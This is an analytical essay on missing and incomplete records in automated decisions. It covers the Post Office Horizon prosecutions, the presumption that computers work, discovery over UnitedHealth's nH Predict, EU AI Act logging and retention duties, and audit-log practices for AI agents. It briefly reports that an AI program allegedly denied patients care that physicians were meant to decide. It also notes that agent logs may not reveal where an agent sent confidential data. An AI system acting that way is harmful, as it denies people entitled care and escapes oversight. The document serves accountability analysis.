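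Even the audit data, which the Court of Appeal described as complete and accurate, had faults. The Independent reports that the public inquiry into the scandal later heard that a subpostmaster had noticed missing transactions in March 2008. Fujitsu staff reinserted them remotely a month later, and the audit data did not show that they had ever been missing. A witness thought it "highly likely" that nobody would have discovered this if the subpostmaster had not produced a report on giro cheques. The other records were not always reliable either. *Prosecutions and Appeals* (2021) cites evidence that in PEAKs, Fujitsu sometimes attributed problems to user error when the cause was unknown or might have been a fault in Horizon.

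Internal Post Office documents suggest a motive for not disclosing faults in Horizon. According to a 2010 note, if a bug then affecting about 40 branches became widely known, it could affect legal cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". In 2013, on the advice of the barrister Simon Clarke, the Post Office started weekly calls to collect information about Horizon's faults. After the third call, Clarke heard that someone had ordered staff to destroy the minutes of an earlier call, and that the Post Office had been advised: "If it's not minuted it's not in the public domain and therefore not disclosable."

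Clarke replied that this was wrong in criminal law. Investigators in England have to record relevant information as well as keep it, so a prosecutor can't avoid disclosure by writing nothing down. Rule 37(e) contains no equivalent duty to create a record.

The subpostmasters eventually saw the Known Error Log because their civil case was big enough to force the Post Office to disclose it. In *July Compensation Hearings*, a submission to the inquiry, the barrister Paul Marshall wrote that the Post Office had strenuously resisted disclosure, partly by doubting that the log existed. In the criminal appeals, the Post Office accepted that 39 of the 42 appellants had not had a fair trial, but argued that Horizon's reliability was not essential to the other three cases. The court quashed 39 convictions, according to the New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021).

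### The presumption that computers work

Before 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence in an English court had to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this requirement. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. If the defendant can show that it may not have been, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

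A defendant usually needs a computer's records to raise doubt about its reliability. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an article by a participant in a House of Lords debate, argues that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. In the Horizon cases, the best evidence of faults was in documents that the Post Office could obtain and defendants could not. A subpostmaster who suspected a fault but couldn't identify one had little chance of shifting the burden of proof. The Post Office made this worse by telling subpostmasters that they had to prove a shortfall was not their responsibility.

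Abolishing the presumption might not have prevented these convictions. The Post Office had witness statements from a Fujitsu employee vouching for Horizon, and a court that demanded proof might have accepted them. According to Clarke, the employee knew of at least two bugs and did not mention them. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the data. The Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge against Josephine Hamilton if she repaid £36,644, and told her it would not accept her plea if she blamed the computer. Without full disclosure, a stricter rule on computer evidence could have falsely reassured the courts.

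Between January and April 2025, the UK government asked for views on changing the presumption. The proposed change would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude material that a device records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result. Probable Futures, a research project, wanted prosecutors and software developers to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable. The government warned that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked.

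On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but they would have to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the debate, which left the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He noted that France, Germany and India were more restrictive about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned.

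Arbuthnot also asked the minister to change the rules for civil cases, according to another extract from Parallel Parliament. A reform limited to criminal trials would not help someone sued by a company on the basis of its own accounting software.

American federal courts may also get a new rule on machine evidence. The law review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to AI-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert.

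### A dispute over access to an insurer's records

In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, patients' representatives allege that it used an AI program called nH Predict to deny people care after they left hospital. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions. The two sides have also disagreed about which records the insurer has to hand over, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on this in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

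| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Policies and training for skilled nursing facility claims since 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it says it does not use nH Predict |
| Performance, pay and disciplinary records of staff who recommend post-hospital care | Disciplinary records of all staff at naviHealth, the subsidiary that uses the program |
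| Documents on government investigations into AI in these claims | Documents on internal investigations into other algorithms |
| The work and membership of its AI Review Board | Broad financial data on its businesses |

The order fits the legal question quite well. To find out whether doctors really made the decisions, the patients' side needs to know what the insurer told its staff and how it rewarded them. The judge included records from before UnitedHealth started using the program in 2019 so that the patients' side could see how the company's practices changed. She cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled after the change.

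But without the data and rules, the patients' side cannot rerun a prediction to check whether the program was wrong about a particular patient. The patients also had to show that a record was relevant before they could see it. When they asked for policies at other kinds of facility, UnitedHealth produced a sworn statement that it did not use nH Predict there. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge refused the request. Requiring proof of relevance is a reasonable way to prevent speculative searches, but it favours the party that already knows what its records contain.

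Even the records that the judge did grant took time to obtain. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the insurer got an extra month because of the volume of documents, which covered nearly a decade. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then extended the deadline again. By August, the two sides were also arguing over the insurer's filings with the government agency that runs Medicare. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth had answered a request for those filings with objections but no documents. The insurer may have had good grounds for its objections, but patients who need care after leaving hospital can't wait years to find out why it was refused.

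### Whether silence should count against the record-keeper

The best argument for counting a gap against the organisation is that it controls the evidence. The city chose its software, wrote its contract with the supplier and decided what officials had to record, and the claimant could do nothing about any of this. If a gap does not count against the city, it has little reason to keep a record that might embarrass it. The advice about the Post Office's minutes shows that people sometimes think this way.

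The argument against assuming the worst when a record is missing is that records also disappear for innocent reasons, so a court that makes this assumption will often be wrong. Suppose 200 claimants challenge refusals for which the city has no recorded grounds. A migration to a new system lost 180 of the records, and 18 of those 180 refusals were wrong. Officials deleted the other 20 records to hide mistakes, and all 20 of those refusals were wrong.

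If the court always decides against the city, it corrects all 38 wrong refusals but also overturns 162 right ones, at the expense of taxpayers or other claimants. If it decides against the city only where claimants prove deliberate deletion, it overturns no right refusals but leaves at least 18 wrong ones in place, and probably more, because people who delete evidence rarely document it well. If claimants can prove only half of the deliberate deletions, 28 wrong refusals stand.

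Sending all 200 claims back would be better than either rule, as long as the claimants can still prove their entitlement. The city would have to redo a lot of work but would not have to pay the 162 people who were not entitled. It might also need to pay interim benefits to people who could lose their homes while they wait. Shifting the burden of proof makes more sense when a fresh decision is impossible, for instance because the claimant needs an old bank statement that no longer exists. The city could still win with other evidence, such as its supplier's logs.

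None of this justifies treating criminal prosecutions the same way. A subpostmaster cannot get back the months she spent in prison, while a false finding against the Post Office would have lost it a conviction and perhaps some money. A prosecutor who cannot produce the records behind an accusation can also drop the case. There is a good argument for making the prosecution bear the risk of a gap in the records, even when nobody hid anything.

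An adverse inference can also resolve one person's case without revealing what went wrong. If the court assumes the city's missing record would have shown a mistake, the Mill Road claimant gets her benefit. But nobody learns that the register listed her flat twice, so the software may still be counting an extra address for her neighbours.

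## What record-keeping rules require and leave open

A court can only guess what a missing record contained, but legislators can act earlier by requiring organisations to keep records. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, contains one of the broadest duties of this kind, which applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Some of these are products, such as medical devices, or safety parts of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The rest are systems for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and deciding who gets public benefits.

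If the city in the housing case were in the EU, its software would normally count as high-risk under Annex III of the EU's AI Act, because it assesses eligibility for a public benefit. But the Act doesn't cover software that only applies rules people wrote. The Mill Road score added eight points for each address. The Act's logging rules would apply if a model learned that number from past claims, but probably not if a programmer chose it, even though the claimant would be refused either way.

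### What a high-risk system has to log

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. They must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
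- letting the deployer monitor how it operates.

All of these concern the system's general performance, not a person's ability to challenge a decision. A log that revealed a sudden rise in high scores would be useful for each of them, even if it didn't show which addresses the software had counted for one claimant.

Article 12 lists no log fields for a benefits system. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for gaps in organisations' answers to compliance questionnaires. The paper treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. The list is sensible, but it is the paper's interpretation of the law. A city whose log omitted the input could argue that it had broken no rule, and a regulator would have to reply that nobody can monitor a system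 without knowing its input.

Article 12's wording also lets a provider comply by building in the ability to log, whether or not anyone turns logging on. *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, comes closest to requiring deployers to turn it on, because they must follow the provider's instructions and use them to monitor the system. The city must therefore leave logging on if the instructions require it, but its duty is much less clear if they describe logging as optional, as Axon's guide does with keeping first drafts.

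Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a street. For these systems, the log must at least be able to show:

- when each use started and ended
- which database the system searched
- the input data for searches that led to a match
- who verified the results.

This would help someone reviewing a mistaken arrest. However, the minimum includes input data only when there was a match, the same selection that spoiled the officer's figures in South Wales. A police force could log everything on the list and still be unable to calculate whether its software wrongly flags men more often than women. The list also requires the verifier's identity, but not a record of what the verifier saw or why they agreed.

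When police use such a system to search recorded footage, Article 26 also requires them to document each use in the police file, whether or not it finds anyone. In some investigations they can start searching and ask for authorisation up to 48 hours later. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the personal data linked to that search. Deletion protects the person they were looking for, but it leaves less evidence about searches that police should not have made.

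### Six months of logs and a challenge after eight

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions have to keep their logs with the documents that financial-services law requires them to keep.

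The software scored the Mill Road claim on 3 March, so the minimum period ended on 3 September. The claimant complained in November.

| Record | Duty under the AI Act | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the score | Whoever controls the log keeps it for at least six months | May have gone in September |
| The four addresses as scored | No article names them | May never have been in the log |
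| Design of model 3.2 | Provider keeps technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market | Should still exist |
| Official's clicks and grounds | None, if only the city's own case software holds them | Depends on the city's other rules |

A regulator could therefore find out years later how the software weighed addresses in general, but after September it might not be able to tell how many addresses the software had counted for this claimant.

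The claimant's lawyer could argue that six months was too short, because an appropriate period for keeping a benefits system's logs must last as long as people can challenge its results. In Britain, for instance, a housing-benefit claimant normally has a month to appeal, but a tribunal can accept a late appeal up to 13 months after the decision. The argument is a good one, but the supplier would already have deleted the log, and winning would not recover it.

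The rule that each party must keep only the logs under its control matters most when the supplier runs the scoring service. The supplier must then keep the logs, and the city may have none to keep. If the supplier rents a language model from a third company, neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) clearly requires that company to keep its own logs for the claimant's benefit.

Data protection law can also encourage early deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. A cautious data protection officer might therefore decide to delete everything as soon as the AI Act's six-month minimum has passed.

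Neither retention article requires anyone to stop deleting logs when a claimant complains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, gave the EU's AI Office the power to order an operator to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. But the office supervises only some systems, such as those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and would probably have no role in the city's case.

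### A right to an explanation

Under the Act, the claimant can ask for an explanation but has no right to read the logs. *Article 86*, in the Commission's edition, entitles people to a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of nearly any Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

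The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right would cover a refusal that an official confirmed. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Job applicants in New York often don't know whether an automated system was used to assess them.

However, Article 86 does not require the deployer to keep the information an explanation would need. Without the log, the city could reply, "Our software rated your claim as high risk, and an official confirmed the refusal," which does describe the software's role. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the city would have to tell the claimant about the four addresses, which it can't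 do if nobody kept them.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions the right's practical effect, arguing that Article 86 covers only certain high-risk systems and is secondary to the right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. This objection is strong when software rejects a loan application by itself. It is weaker for the Mill Road claim because the city would say that an official made the decision, which could take it outside the data protection rule.

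### When the duties start

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The right to an explanation is in a part of the Act that the amendment did not postpone, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's page on *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. That could create a 16-month period when people have a right to an explanation but nobody has to log what the explanation depends on. It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right during that period, because the EU also postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk.

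Operators of many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly. If a supplier sells credit-scoring software to one bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union. A bank could use that software in 2035 without having to keep logs under the AI Act, although financial-services law might require some records.

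Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city had installed its software before December 2027, it could wait until the 2030 deadline unless the design changed significantly. Replacing model 3.2 with model 4.0, which gives each address six points instead of eight, might count as a significant change, though the supplier has some reason to argue that it doesn't.

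### The logging standards

Technical standards could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) is an international standard from ISO. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part is the draft prEN 18229-1, comes from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Both are voluntary. But if the Commission recognises a European standard for the AI Act, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The events that standard lists for logging could then become the usual minimum.

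Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that neither standard was final. The international one had just become a final draft, and the European one had gone out for public comment. ISO lists the international standard as "under publication", in production steps that take up to seven weeks. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry in the catalogue of the European standards project StandICT.eu, still lists it as a final draft, possibly because nobody has updated the catalogue.

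The European versions will take longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027 for Europe's adoption of the international standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 for the other standard, which went out for comment more than 15 months after its due date. If neither is delayed again, providers will have about six months to apply them before the Annex III duties begin.

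CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the response to the public draft is positive. The committee would then deal with comments in the next version. The logging draft has no test for missing events, and if it takes this route, the first version may be published without one even if a commenter points out the omission.

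According to ISO's abstract, the draft describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events, and a shared structure for the entries (an information model). Organisations are to use the draft with a risk management system. According to iTeh Standards, the draft aims to make logs useful for auditing and long-term oversight while taking account of security, privacy and performance.

The European draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. According to iTeh Standards, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. Such a standard could specify that the city's supplier should log the model version, but it is less likely to specify what housing officials should write down when they refuse someone.

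### Rules in other countries

Other governments regulate different things. California treats the data as an employment record, Canada instructs its own departments, and Britain gives rights to the person affected. Australia has begun with public descriptions of automated decisions.

| Regime | Who has the duty | What they must record or provide | For how long | Who may see it | Consequence of failure |
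|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months, if they control the logs | Regulators; the person affected can ask for an explanation | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
| California's employment rules | Employers | Data that went into or came out of automated decisions | Four years, and longer if there is a complaint | The state's civil rights agency, and workers who sue | Investigation or lawsuit |
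| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | An impact assessment and records of decisions | Usually at least two years after last use, for personal information | The public sees the assessment; people can request their own files | Measures within the government |
| UK Article 22C | Organisations that make significant, solely automated decisions | Information about the decision; no set record | No set period | The person affected | Action by the data protection regulator |
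| Australia's privacy law, from 10 December 2026 | Federal agencies and the businesses it covers | A description of significant automated decisions in the privacy policy | No period for individual cases | Anyone | Action by the privacy regulator |

California's rules, which took effect in October 2025, come closest to what a claimant needs. Employers must keep the data they used in an automated decision as well as the result. If the Mill Road claimant had been applying for a job in California, the employer would have had to keep the four addresses. Employers must keep these records for four years, which is longer than the three years a worker has to complain to the state's civil rights agency. Once an employer learns of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records until the case is over. But the rules don't require recruiters to record why they agreed with a score.

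Canada's two-year period comes from its general privacy regulations, which also require a department that receives a request for someone's file to keep it until the person has had a chance to exercise their rights. The directive is unusually specific about what a good record contains. Its impact assessment is a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether an audit trail identifies the version of the system behind each decision and whether the department logs overrides. Good answers can lower the system's impact score, and a lower score brings lighter duties, but a department can answer "no" and still go ahead with the system.

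Canada's directive also requires departments to secure the right to access and test proprietary software. The New South Wales housing department had no such right when its tenant asked how the software had calculated her subsidy.

Article 22C gives people in Britain the right to get information about solely automated decisions and to contest them. As Huq notes, it also lets them put their side of the case and have a human intervene. Whether the claimant had these rights would depend on what the official did during those two minutes in March. A log entry showing that he opened no documents would help her argue that his involvement was not meaningful. If the city doesn't log which documents officials open, she loses the best evidence for that argument. The city must be able to demonstrate that it complies with data protection law, which gives it some reason to keep the log anyway.

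Australia's government is still developing a legal framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. In 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients, recommended a consistent framework that would give people a clear way to seek a review and let independent experts examine business rules and algorithms. If the government follows that advice, experts could find a rule that counts one flat twice, but they could not tell which claimants it had affected unless the agency also had to keep the data from each decision.

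### The missing test of completeness

An inspector can easily check whether an organisation's retention policy meets a minimum period. Driouich and colleagues tested their software on 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems, and it identified retention gaps without error by comparing the stated period with six months. But it checked only what organisations had written about their systems, so a company that promised to keep logs for a year and deleted them after a month would have passed.

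Checking whether a log contains every event is much harder, and none of the rules in the table requires an organisation to compare its log with an independent record. A regulator could ask for such a record, but the city would not have to create it beforehand. If the software failed to log 200 of its 10,000 scores, the city could keep the other 9,800 for the full six months and appear to comply fully with Article 26(6).

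Draft guidance for AI agents has similar gaps. Zhao and colleagues examined a September 2026 draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action the agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum without showing where the agent sent a confidential document. Zhao and colleagues also point out that requiring more fields would not reveal events that were never recorded.

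Records also commonly omit human actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, and the paper proposes a minimum record of these interactions. In the case of the manager who told officials to confirm every high score, for example, the system's log would show hundreds of confirmations and no errors.

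A regulator might not accept the paper's claim that Article 12 requires such a record, since the article is about events a system can record automatically. The Act's human oversight requirement may be a better basis for requiring one.

### The case for flexible rules

The AI Act is vague for some good reasons. The same article applies to exam marking, border control and medical devices, and a list of fields that suited one would suit the others poorly. Detailed forms also don't guarantee useful answers, as shown by the platform that entered "VIDE" in the EU's database. A provider that has to fill in 50 compulsory fields may never consider whether its system needs to record anything else.

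The EU has recently moved further towards flexibility. The amending regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the plans providers write for monitoring their systems after sale, so that providers can fit these plans to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. It must also write guidelines on applying several of the Act's duties, including those in Article 12 and, since the amendment, Article 26. These guidelines could name the fields that a benefits system should log without making hospitals log them too.

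Longer retention also puts more personal data at risk. If the city decides 10,000 claims a year, six months of logs cover about 5,000 decisions, while four years cover 40,000. Those logs contain addresses, incomes and family details that someone could steal or misuse, and most of the claimants will never challenge their decisions.

These arguments justify leaving the fields open more than they justify leaving the retention period open. A legislator doesn't need to understand a scoring model to require its logs to be kept until the deadline for a challenge has passed, or to forbid deletion once somebody complains. California's rules do both for employment. Under a rule like that with a 13-month deadline, the log of the Mill Road score would still have existed in November, but it would have listed the four addresses only if the supplier had chosen to record them.

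## Practices that reduce the gaps, and what they cost

The city can decide what to record, rather than leaving that choice to its supplier, and write the decision into the contract before anybody complains. The procedure below combines measures that researchers, auditors and government departments have proposed or used separately. Nobody appears to have tested all nine steps together.

1. List the questions that a later reviewer will ask.
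2. Derive the fields from those questions, and drop any field that answers none of them.
3. Name an owner for each record, by post, so that the duty survives when someone leaves.
4. Capture the fields automatically at the moment of decision.
5. Ask officials for reasons when they accept the software's recommendation as well as when they override it, at least in a random sample of cases.
6. Store the version of everything that affected the result, including thresholds and screens.
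7. Write access to the supplier's records into the contract, and say how long the supplier must keep them.
8. Suspend deletion as soon as a complaint arrives.
9. Hand over a list of known gaps with the records.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that trying to record everything, without considering who will need the records, can leave gaps. A city that bases its records on the data its software already produces will probably record server response times but not the reasons for its refusals.

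For the Mill Road claim, the first four steps might produce this list.

| Reviewer's question | Field | Owner | How the city captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the software have the right facts? | The form as submitted; each address as scored, with its source | Benefits data manager | The software saves both when it scores the claim |
| Would the same rules give the same score? | Score; threshold; versions of the model, data-preparation code and register | Contract manager | The supplier returns them with the score |
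| What did the official see? | Copy of the screen, including any generated summary | Case-system manager | The system saves it when the official clicks |
| Why did the official agree? | One sentence that names a fact about this claim | The official | The system asks for it before sending the letter |
| Did the official have a real choice? | Instructions in force, with author, reason and end date | Head of benefits | Managers enter them before they take effect |
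| What did the city tell the claimant? | The letter as sent | Correspondence manager | The mailing company returns a copy |

Recording the source of each address is a small addition, but it would have put "14B Mill Road (form)" next to "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road (register)". The official might then have noticed the duplicate in March.

A short list like this omits the answers to questions that nobody foresaw. The alternative is to keep a much larger log and help people navigate it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that does this for AI agents. The software keeps the detailed entries but groups them, and it links each of the agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks that support it. The evidence so far consists of examples from data analysis and coding, so it is unclear how much this would help an auditor with many housing files to review.

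### Recording instructions and approvals

Organisations often leave the decisions in the fifth row of the table in emails and meeting notes. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose putting them in the same chronological log as the technical events. When someone approves a new model version or exempts a team from a rule, the log records their name, their reason, what the decision covers and any limits on it. An organisation can also require approval before a deployment. The city could treat its threshold the same way, using software that blocks a change from 70 to 75 until a manager enters a reason.

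This would not have caught the manager's spoken instruction to confirm every high score, so an auditor would still have to talk to the officials.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program, which they call a proof of concept, to show that developers can add such a log to existing software with few changes. Their two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, are hypothetical. They leave it to future field experiments to test whether an audit trail changes how people behave.

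Capturing records automatically seems to add little delay. *Auditable Agents* reports on a program that intercepts each action an AI agent proposes, checks it against a policy and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were about 23 milliseconds or less. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay. But the researchers tested their own program, and they have not yet used it for a complete audit of a working system.

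Reconstructing a record afterwards works less well. The same paper describes a method for hiding statistical signals in the text that AI agents generate, so an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens correctly. This could help identify which agent wrote a misleading summary, but it cannot recover information that was never saved, such as an address.

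### Reasons typed to satisfy a form

The UK has recently abolished a duty that resembles step five. Police officers who looked up or disclosed personal data in their systems had to record a justification. According to PublicTechnology's *More standards for NHS and fewer requirements for police officers* (2024), the government called this an unnecessary burden and estimated that abolishing it would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time a year. It also argued that people who misuse data are "highly unlikely to admit to this in a formal log".

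Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the requirement to log a justification but kept the requirement to log the date and time. The change is now in force, since the section is in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* and ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, updated June 2026) states that all of the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

The government's argument is convincing about dishonest officers but weaker for honest mistakes, which are probably more common in a benefits office. A sincere reason, such as the Mill Road official's note about Flat 2, can help reveal those mistakes.

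Even honest officials will start pasting in stock phrases if the software asks them for a reason 40 times a day. Shi and DiFranzo similarly write that constant approval requests from AI agents can lead to habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. The best remedy is to ask less often. If the city makes 10,000 decisions a year and a useful sentence takes two minutes to write, giving a reason every time would take about 333 hours. Giving one for all 4,300 refusals and overrides, and for a random tenth of the other 5,700 decisions, would take about 162 hours.

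This leaves 5,130 decisions without a stated reason. Someone who received housing benefit but thinks the amount is too low would usually find no explanation of the decision. The city is assuming that people challenge refusals more often than awards, and it should check this against its own appeals.

A reviewer can still use the random tenth to learn about the other decisions. In the earlier immigration example, suppose the software asks for a reason in 90 of the 900 accepted cases, chosen at random, and officials mention a doubt in nine. The reviewer can estimate that officials would have mentioned a doubt in 5% to 18% of the accepted cases, or roughly 45 to 160 of them. The software should pick the cases only after the official has clicked "accept". Otherwise, officials might take more care over the cases they know they will have to explain.

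The city can also count how often the same sentence appears in different files. If "Refused under housing policy" appears 700 times, officials are filling in the field without explaining the individual decision. Replacing free text with a list of codes would be quicker, but it would reduce the remark about Flat 2 to a code like the East office's Code 14.

### Keeping less, for different lengths of time

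Full records contain claimants' private details and show how the city's staff spend their day. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may interest police or surveillance programmes. The city can limit the risk by dividing its records into layers and deleting the most intrusive layers first.

| Layer | Contents | Kept for | What the city gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Every click and document view, with times | Six months | By November, nobody can tell how long the official spent on the Mill Road claim |
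| Decision record | The fields in the earlier table | 13 months, the limit for a late appeal | Someone who discovers a mistake after two years has nothing to replay |
| Statistics | Counts by month, office, outcome and software version, without names | Ten years | Nobody can study a group that the city did not count, such as disabled claimants |

The first of these losses is serious because it deprives the claimant of her best evidence that the official's involvement was not meaningful. The city could keep the traces of a random 5% of claims for longer. An auditor could then check whether officials generally read the documents, but 19 out of 20 claimants would still have no trace of their own.

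Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing information about a text instead of the text itself where possible. For instance, a log can contain a hash or a redacted summary and point to a fuller record that fewer people may open. A hash works well for proving that a document is unchanged, but a reviewer could not read the four addresses from a hash of the list. Hashes also protect short entries poorly, because anyone with the city's address register could hash every address in it and look for a match.

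Restricting access to records preserves more evidence than deleting them. The city could let an auditor compare refusals across thousands of claims while each claimant sees only her own file. Claimants would then have to trust the auditor's account of any pattern in the refusals. The city should also log who opens the records, which would create another record of staff activity.

Whether managers should see the traces is a harder question. *Housing Benefit quality assurance process*, a UK government guide, recommends that councils record every error they find and use the record for training, working practices and performance discussions. That makes sense for managing a team, but it could discourage officials from admitting doubts. The city could reserve the traces and written reasons for disputes and audits, and give managers only the results of ordinary quality checks, but it would then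 take longer to notice an official who never reads anything.

*Auditable Agents* lists selective recording, redaction and restricted access as possible ways to reconcile detailed logs with data protection law. It says it has not established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

### When a complaint arrives

An instruction to suspend deletion has to reach everyone who holds a copy of the records. When the Mill Road claimant complains in November, the city has to stop its own deletion schedule and tell its supplier and mailing company to do the same. The supplier needs the reference number it used for the scoring request, so the city must have stored that number in March. Staff also have to recognise that an angry phone call can be a complaint.

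The suspension of deletion should cover the old address register and the software versions as well as the claimant's own file. This takes little extra storage, because one copy of the register serves every complaint from that period. However, the city also keeps other residents' addresses for longer than it otherwise would, and it has to justify that under data protection law.

A city can give the reviewer a list of known gaps along with the records. It might state that its supplier's logs are missing for the morning of 14 June, that it kept no screen copies before May, and that it deletes traces after six months. The list helps the other side, so the city's lawyers may object, but it also stops the reviewer from treating an innocent gap as suspicious or an empty field as proof that nothing happened.

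*Auditable Agents* proposes a standard disclosure of this sort, a card with six questions about what an AI agent's logs contain. The last question is what happens when logs are missing. The researchers answered that their own program has no built-in way to recover missing logs and depends on outside evidence. A city's supplier could answer as frankly before the city signed the contract.

### Measuring completeness

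The city can find many of the gaps in its records before a claimant does. It should start by comparing its decision log with a total from another source. Suppose its web portal and mailroom counted 10,000 applications last year, but the log has 9,780 entries. Another 150 applications are still waiting and 40 people withdrew theirs, which leaves 30 unexplained. Coverage is excellent overall, at 9,780 out of 9,810, but someone still has to find out what happened to those 30 people.

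Auditors of British housing benefit already make comparisons like this. Audit Scotland's *TGN HBS25 Housing Benefit Subsidy* describes a software tool that reconciles the benefit a council has granted with the benefit it has paid. In England, the DWP's *Module X* covers extra testing of councils' subsidy claims, and a council must show its accountant that the cases in that testing reconcile with those in the original tests. These checks cover public money, and refused claimants receive none. A city that used payments as its independent total would miss refusals, the decisions people are most likely to contest, so it needs a count of applications.

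The next measure is the share of records that lack each field, broken down by office and outcome. Suppose two offices, East and West, each granted 3,000 claims and refused 2,000. The copy of the screen is missing for 2% of the grants in both offices, 3% of East's refusals and 30% of West's. The overall figure of 7.8% would hide the high rate among West's refusals. The cause may be a fault on West's refusal page or something its officials do, and nobody should compare the two offices' refusals until the city has found out which. The count should treat "n/a" and a full stop as missing, or staff will soon discover that the software accepts them.

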